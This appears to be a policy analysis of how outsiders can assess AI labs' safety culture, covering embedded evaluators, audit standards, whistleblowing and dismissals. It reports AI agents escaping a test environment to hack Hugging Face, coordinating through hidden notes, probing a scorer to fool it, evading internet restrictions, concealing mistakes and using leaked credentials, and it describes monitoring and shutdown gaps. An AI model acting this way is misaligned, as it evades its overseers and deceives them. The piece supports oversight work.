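Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, perhaps months before release. Many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself. And models can increasingly tell when they are being tested.

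The Hugging Face break-in supports the first reason, since it happened earlier in development than any test of a finished product. Charnock and colleagues report that during one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%. Signs of scheming can also increase partway through training, and if the model then learns to phrase its reasoning innocuously, a tester who received only the final version would not see them.

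Apollo would benefit from more embedded work, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat, but its argument is sound for risks like these. It does not follow that every kind of deep access is useful for every question. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only ask a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, she can examine its internal workings, including the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. "Outside-the-box" access gives her information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as code, data, documentation and internal test results.

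White-box access is nearly useless for judging culture, though it may be the best way to find a hidden flaw in a model. A model's weights would be identical whether the staff had debated its release for a week or approved it in five minutes, but the emails and test records would differ. Goodfire may see deeper into OpenAI's models than any other assessor and still learn less about the organization than someone who has its meeting notes.

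Transluce, which is about to start its own embedded work, warns that such assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". An embedded evaluator sees a lot, but readers have to trust its judgement, as they did when Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. When a company publishes its test results, hundreds of people can look for mistakes that one team missed. Both are worth having, because embedded evaluators could make those publications more reliable by checking them.

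### Proposed standards for the contracts

OpenAI is right that no binding standard exists, but there are several proposals. Brundage and colleagues, whose cost estimates for audits appeared earlier, define four AI Assurance Levels, each of which supports a stronger conclusion:

- At the first level, limited assurance, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.
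- At the second, moderate assurance, she might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for one particular model.
- At the third, high assurance, she could watch every major training run and release as it happened, and rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size.
- At the fourth, very high assurance, her conclusion should hold even if the company is trying hard to deceive her. This would take tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams.

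Brundage and colleagues designed the fourth level partly for agreements between the United States and China. In January they recommended the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

The current arrangements do not fit neatly into these levels. Transluce's six weeks are typical of the first level, although it will see internal tests and transcripts that first-level auditors often do not. Apollo has enough time for the second. METR comes closest to the third at Anthropic, but during the study of research speed it lacked a third-level auditor's authority to examine whatever it chose. None of these evaluators is tasked with assessing safety culture, which also becomes part of an auditor's work at the third level.

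A second proposal, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), concerns the terms of the contract rather than the depth of the audit. It has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, as one example of the rules that signatories want companies to adopt. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

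The signatories want evaluators to be independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Each company should bring in several organizations and let them disagree openly. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit. The company must not retaliate when it dislikes a finding. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff".

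Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. The deal conflicts with the first condition because Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. OpenAI does well on the second condition because it chose four organizations with different skills. It falls short on the last, and its ban on results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the third. Many of the signatories work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Transluce, and so have a stake in better terms. That does not make the conditions unreasonable, since most of them resemble what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors already have.

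Charnock and colleagues go further on what should happen after the evaluators report. They recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The company would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and later progress reports. It would have to give evaluators a specific reason for denying any of their requests for information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body.

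Companies understandably object that an evaluator working in their offices will see trade secrets unrelated to her assignment, may uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and will take up busy employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Of these measures, only supervision could spoil a study of culture, since few employees will speak candidly to an evaluator who is being supervised.

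### What the evaluators will see of the culture

Amodei's pledge began with checking whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, which is close to asking about its culture. Evaluators' assignments since then have mostly concerned the models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models never attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will examine tests, METR a training run, Goodfire the inside of a model, and Accenture a set of safeguards.

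This emphasis is sensible, because a dangerous model can do harm even if its makers are conscientious. But it means evaluators will learn about the culture mainly while checking something else. To test Apollo's third claim, for example, they must find out how much of the models' internal activity anyone was monitoring.

The best opportunity for evaluators may be to examine what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Charnock and colleagues divide the assessment of monitoring into three parts: whether monitors cover the important activity, whether they recognize harmful behaviour, and whether a person reviews the flags in time. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic covered most of the first two, and METR does not mention the third in its account. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage, and that it sometimes changes the filters that precede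 it without checking whether they now miss more.

The third part depends most on people. Suppose a monitor reports on Tuesday that a model in training has begun to tamper with its tests. An engineer might read the report that afternoon and pause an expensive run, or the report might sit in a queue until the run ended on Friday. Either way, the records would show when the problem was flagged, when someone reviewed it and when someone decided what to do. METR will see the monitoring records for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it could reconstruct several such episodes. Ten of them would show more about how OpenAI treats bad news than any statement in its safety framework.

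How a company treats its evaluators is also evidence about its safety culture. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. A company that answers difficult requests within a day probably has managers who are used to awkward questions. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because security staff may have good reason to take a week to decide on access to an unreleased model. If several evaluators published their requests in the same format, readers could compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

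Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. Outsiders can watch for whether findings affect decisions, even if the evaluators never mention culture. If Apollo reports that a monitor misses a certain kind of behaviour, what OpenAI does over the next few months will show whether anyone there considered it urgent.

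### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The deadline for hiring them is December 31, 2026. OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting this commitment, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The commitment is much easier to meet than a promise of employee-like access, because signing a contract in December is enough. Transluce's six-week pilot will not end until January, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run well into 2027, so outsiders will have almost no findings from OpenAI's pilots to read by the deadline.

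State law is moving in the same direction. Charnock and colleagues note that the independent audits Illinois requires will be annual. A company therefore cannot cancel them after a bad report, though it can still choose its auditor.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress on frontier AI. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The other two, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

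Government evaluators could stay even if a company wanted them to leave, and they could ask every company the same questions. They would not automatically hear what the staff know, but Congress could help at very little cost by giving them private offices like the ones nuclear inspectors have.

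## Insiders' testimony and incidents

An employee without an evaluator she trusts can still resign and explain why, sign an open letter or call a reporter. The company doesn't choose who speaks out, what they say or when an accident exposes its habits. Outsiders get this evidence without negotiating for access, but they can't control what it covers.

### A resignation and a secret contract

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, much more capable AI, resigned and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for months to get computing power. In reply, Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

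Leike's remark about safety culture was a judgement, and a colleague on a product team might have disagreed with it. His complaint about computing power was easier to check, because OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023. An auditor with the allocation records could have settled it quickly. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so his criticism helped his next employer, but he would presumably have made the same move if he believed what he said.

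That same week the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred people who signed it from saying that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

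Because the agreement barred former OpenAI employees from mentioning it, outsiders could not tell that it was suppressing criticism. Before May 2024, an outsider might have found it mildly reassuring that so few former employees criticized the company. Once the agreement became public, the lack of criticism no longer counted as evidence, even about earlier years. The agreement also showed how the company had prepared for criticism when it did not expect the public to find out. OpenAI dropped the terms quickly, but only after a reporter had exposed them.

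### Two open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were still legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests that they thought signing by name was dangerous.

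The next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. In it, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. About a third of them (394) worked at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

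The first letter's signatories criticized their employers, while the second letter's asked a government to act on every company at once, so the two letters don't show that fear at OpenAI had faded in between. An engineer could sign the second letter and still think her own company was the most careful in the industry. The signatures are good evidence that many staff thought development was moving too fast, but weak evidence about how any one company treats people who object.

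### The three dismissed researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote their letter because OpenAI had just fired them. The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1, 2026, that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. TechCrunch reported their denial on October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

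OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific. The details in the table therefore come from the researchers. The last column lists records that could help settle each case.

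| Researcher | What the dispute concerns | The researcher's account | Records that could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation | His messages, and the policies in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Material he shared while working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable | He told his managers, removed sensitive details and understood that senior leaders supported the work | The material, and his emails with managers |
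| Wang | Her access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident | IT requests and access logs |

The three also deny leaking a story to the technology news site The Information. They say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

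OpenAI may have had good grounds. A lab that cannot control its confidential information will have trouble protecting its models, and employers seldom publish personnel files. But OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing them during the investigation. The public does not have a dated copy of the policies, which would show whose account is closer to the truth.

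The researchers were at least as worried about the colleagues they left behind, who they said had become afraid to speak. If staff believe that OpenAI fired Korbak for talking to evaluators, they will talk to evaluators less, even if he did break a rule. METR could check for this by comparing how often OpenAI's staff wrote to it before and after October 1. The researchers also feared that OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR. In November, however, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, though with limits on whom some assessors may talk to.

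OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Six contested dismissals are harder to attribute to chance than one, but an outsider can't tell whether safety staff fare worse than others without knowing how many people OpenAI fires from its other teams for similar reasons.

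### What silence means

People who leave a company tend to be less happy with it than those who stay, so resignation statements probably make a culture look worse than it is. Those who stay often hold shares that would lose value if they said something damaging, which biases public testimony the other way. Some people also leave for reasons that have little to do with their employer's conduct. In October 2024, Meyer (2024) reported Miles Brundage's exit under the headline *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Brundage, who later led the audit proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for the most advanced AI, but he also said he wanted more freedom to publish.

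Most employees never say anything in public, and an outsider can badly misjudge whether they are content or afraid. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees. At the first, 50 have a serious safety concern, and one in ten of them says so publicly because speaking up is fairly safe. At the second, 300 have such a concern, but they are so afraid that only one in a hundred speaks publicly. The public hears from five critics at the better company and three at the worse one.

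If one in ten spoke up at both companies, the worse one would have 30 critics and the comparison would be accurate. Whistleblower protections should bring companies closer to this. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response, and brief directors every quarter.

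But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who ships products. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so Leike's complaint that safety had taken a back seat would probably not qualify. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not to METR or a newspaper. The three dismissed researchers have not said they were reporting a violation to any of the protected recipients, so the law probably wouldn't cover them.

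SB 53 therefore makes employees' silence informative mainly to the attorney general. If that office receives no disclosures from a company whose safety staff know their rights, that is some evidence that the staff are content. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures, but the figures will be anonymous and combined, so the public still won't be able to tell a company whose employees have reported nothing from one whose employees have all gone to the attorney general.

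### What OpenAI had published before the break-in

Incidents give outsiders evidence that does not depend on anyone's willingness to speak. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

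A careful reader of OpenAI's published policies could have noticed that such models had less protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards during development only for models that reached its "Critical" capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the break-in, applied its processes to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

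In the week it disclosed the incident, OpenAI published encouraging results from a new system for monitoring models that its own staff use. In replays of past misbehaviour, the system caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything it missed to be low severity. At the time, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations where the agents escaped. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An outsider could not have learned from any published document that monitors were not running in those evaluations.

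### How the Hugging Face incident came out

The table combines OpenAI's August account with news reports. The "message board" was a shared file system where agents left notes for one another without permission.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | OpenAI's reports, by August 26 |
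| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation | OpenAI's technical report, August 26 |
| July 5 | The security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, repaired the file system and let evaluations resume | OpenAI's reports, by August 26 |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaked | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI's technical report, August 26 |
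| July 20 | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | OpenAI, July 21 |

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role one day after discovering it, which is fast. But it made that discovery nine days after the first break-in and about eight weeks after one of its teams saw the early signs. The quick disclosure is also weaker evidence of candour because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping its role secret.

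The missed warnings are a more valuable admission, since few outsiders could have discovered them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and that what one team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. But OpenAI made even this admission under some outside pressure. That week Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company may have expected investigators to find the June alert anyway. The alert is in the technical report but not in the shorter post that most people would read.

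The first public account was also incomplete and partly wrong. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models had broken in to steal test solutions. It labelled these findings preliminary and added corrections a week later. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They counted about 700 agents in the attack, while people had imagined only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They also concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

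OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outside investigators whose findings complicated its account. Apart from exceptions the investigators marked, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, according to the statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The decisions most revealing of its culture came in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and the public has only the company's own account of them.

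On that account, OpenAI looks most like Westrum's bureaucratic organization. Nobody seems to have punished the team that saw the first signs, but what it found did not reach the people who needed to know. Models also cheated in training often enough that one more case may not have seemed urgent, much as damaged seals had become routine at NASA before Challenger. A more charitable explanation for the June decision is that on-call staff may have been working carefully with poor tools, if they handled hundreds of alerts that month and misjudged one. The number of alerts and how staff handled the rest would help to distinguish these explanations, and OpenAI could publish that information without helping an attacker.

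### The September pause

Almost every company promises to do better after an incident, so these promises are weak evidence of a good safety culture. The next incident is a better test. In August OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated its test systems more strictly and required monitoring of its stronger models whenever they used tools in training or tests. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

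In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The pause also covered internal use of those models with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

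OpenAI's detection time had therefore improved from days to minutes, but its ability to stop a model had not improved as much. If the alert was in the most severe class, staff also missed their new deadline by a wide margin. The pause was public by September 26, six days after it began.

OpenAI went eleven days without training its best models, which cost it a great deal. Outsiders most want to see decisions like this, which put safety ahead of the schedule. But the evidence is weaker because OpenAI was already under investigation for a similar escape two months earlier, and even a careless company might have stopped in that position. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that during the pause the company had its strongest models attack the new defences, and that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet.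 By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The ability to stop output that quickly directly addresses the September failure, though the 35-second figure is OpenAI's own.

### Why one incident says little about frequency

The Hugging Face incident shows in some detail how OpenAI responded to one emergency, but it is weak evidence of how often such emergencies happen. If a company has one serious break-in during a year, and break-ins occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. The real uncertainty is larger because models and safeguards change every few months.

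Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major companies. If agents at several companies misbehave in similar ways, part of the cause is probably the technology the companies share.

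Counting published incidents would not show which company is safer. Suppose one company has ten incidents in a year, notices eight and publishes them all, while another has 40, notices four and publishes those. The second would look twice as safe despite having four times as many incidents. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, including some in which models had concealed mistakes or used leaked credentials. The earliest dated from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Readers cannot tell whether the company took eleven months to notice that case or to publish it.

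Future delays should be easier to interpret, because OpenAI now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Any employee can flag a case, and any who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership. The procedure will work only if staff are willing to use it, and two weeks after announcing it, OpenAI was in the news for firing three of its safety researchers.

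Incidents that outsiders discover allow a fairer comparison between companies, because a company cannot keep its count low by failing to look. For each incident, an outsider could ask whether the company already knew. If other organizations reported ten break-ins by a company's models and the company had already detected eight of them, it would probably also be catching most of the break-ins that nobody else sees. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. That is only one case, and it would take several more to know whether it is typical.
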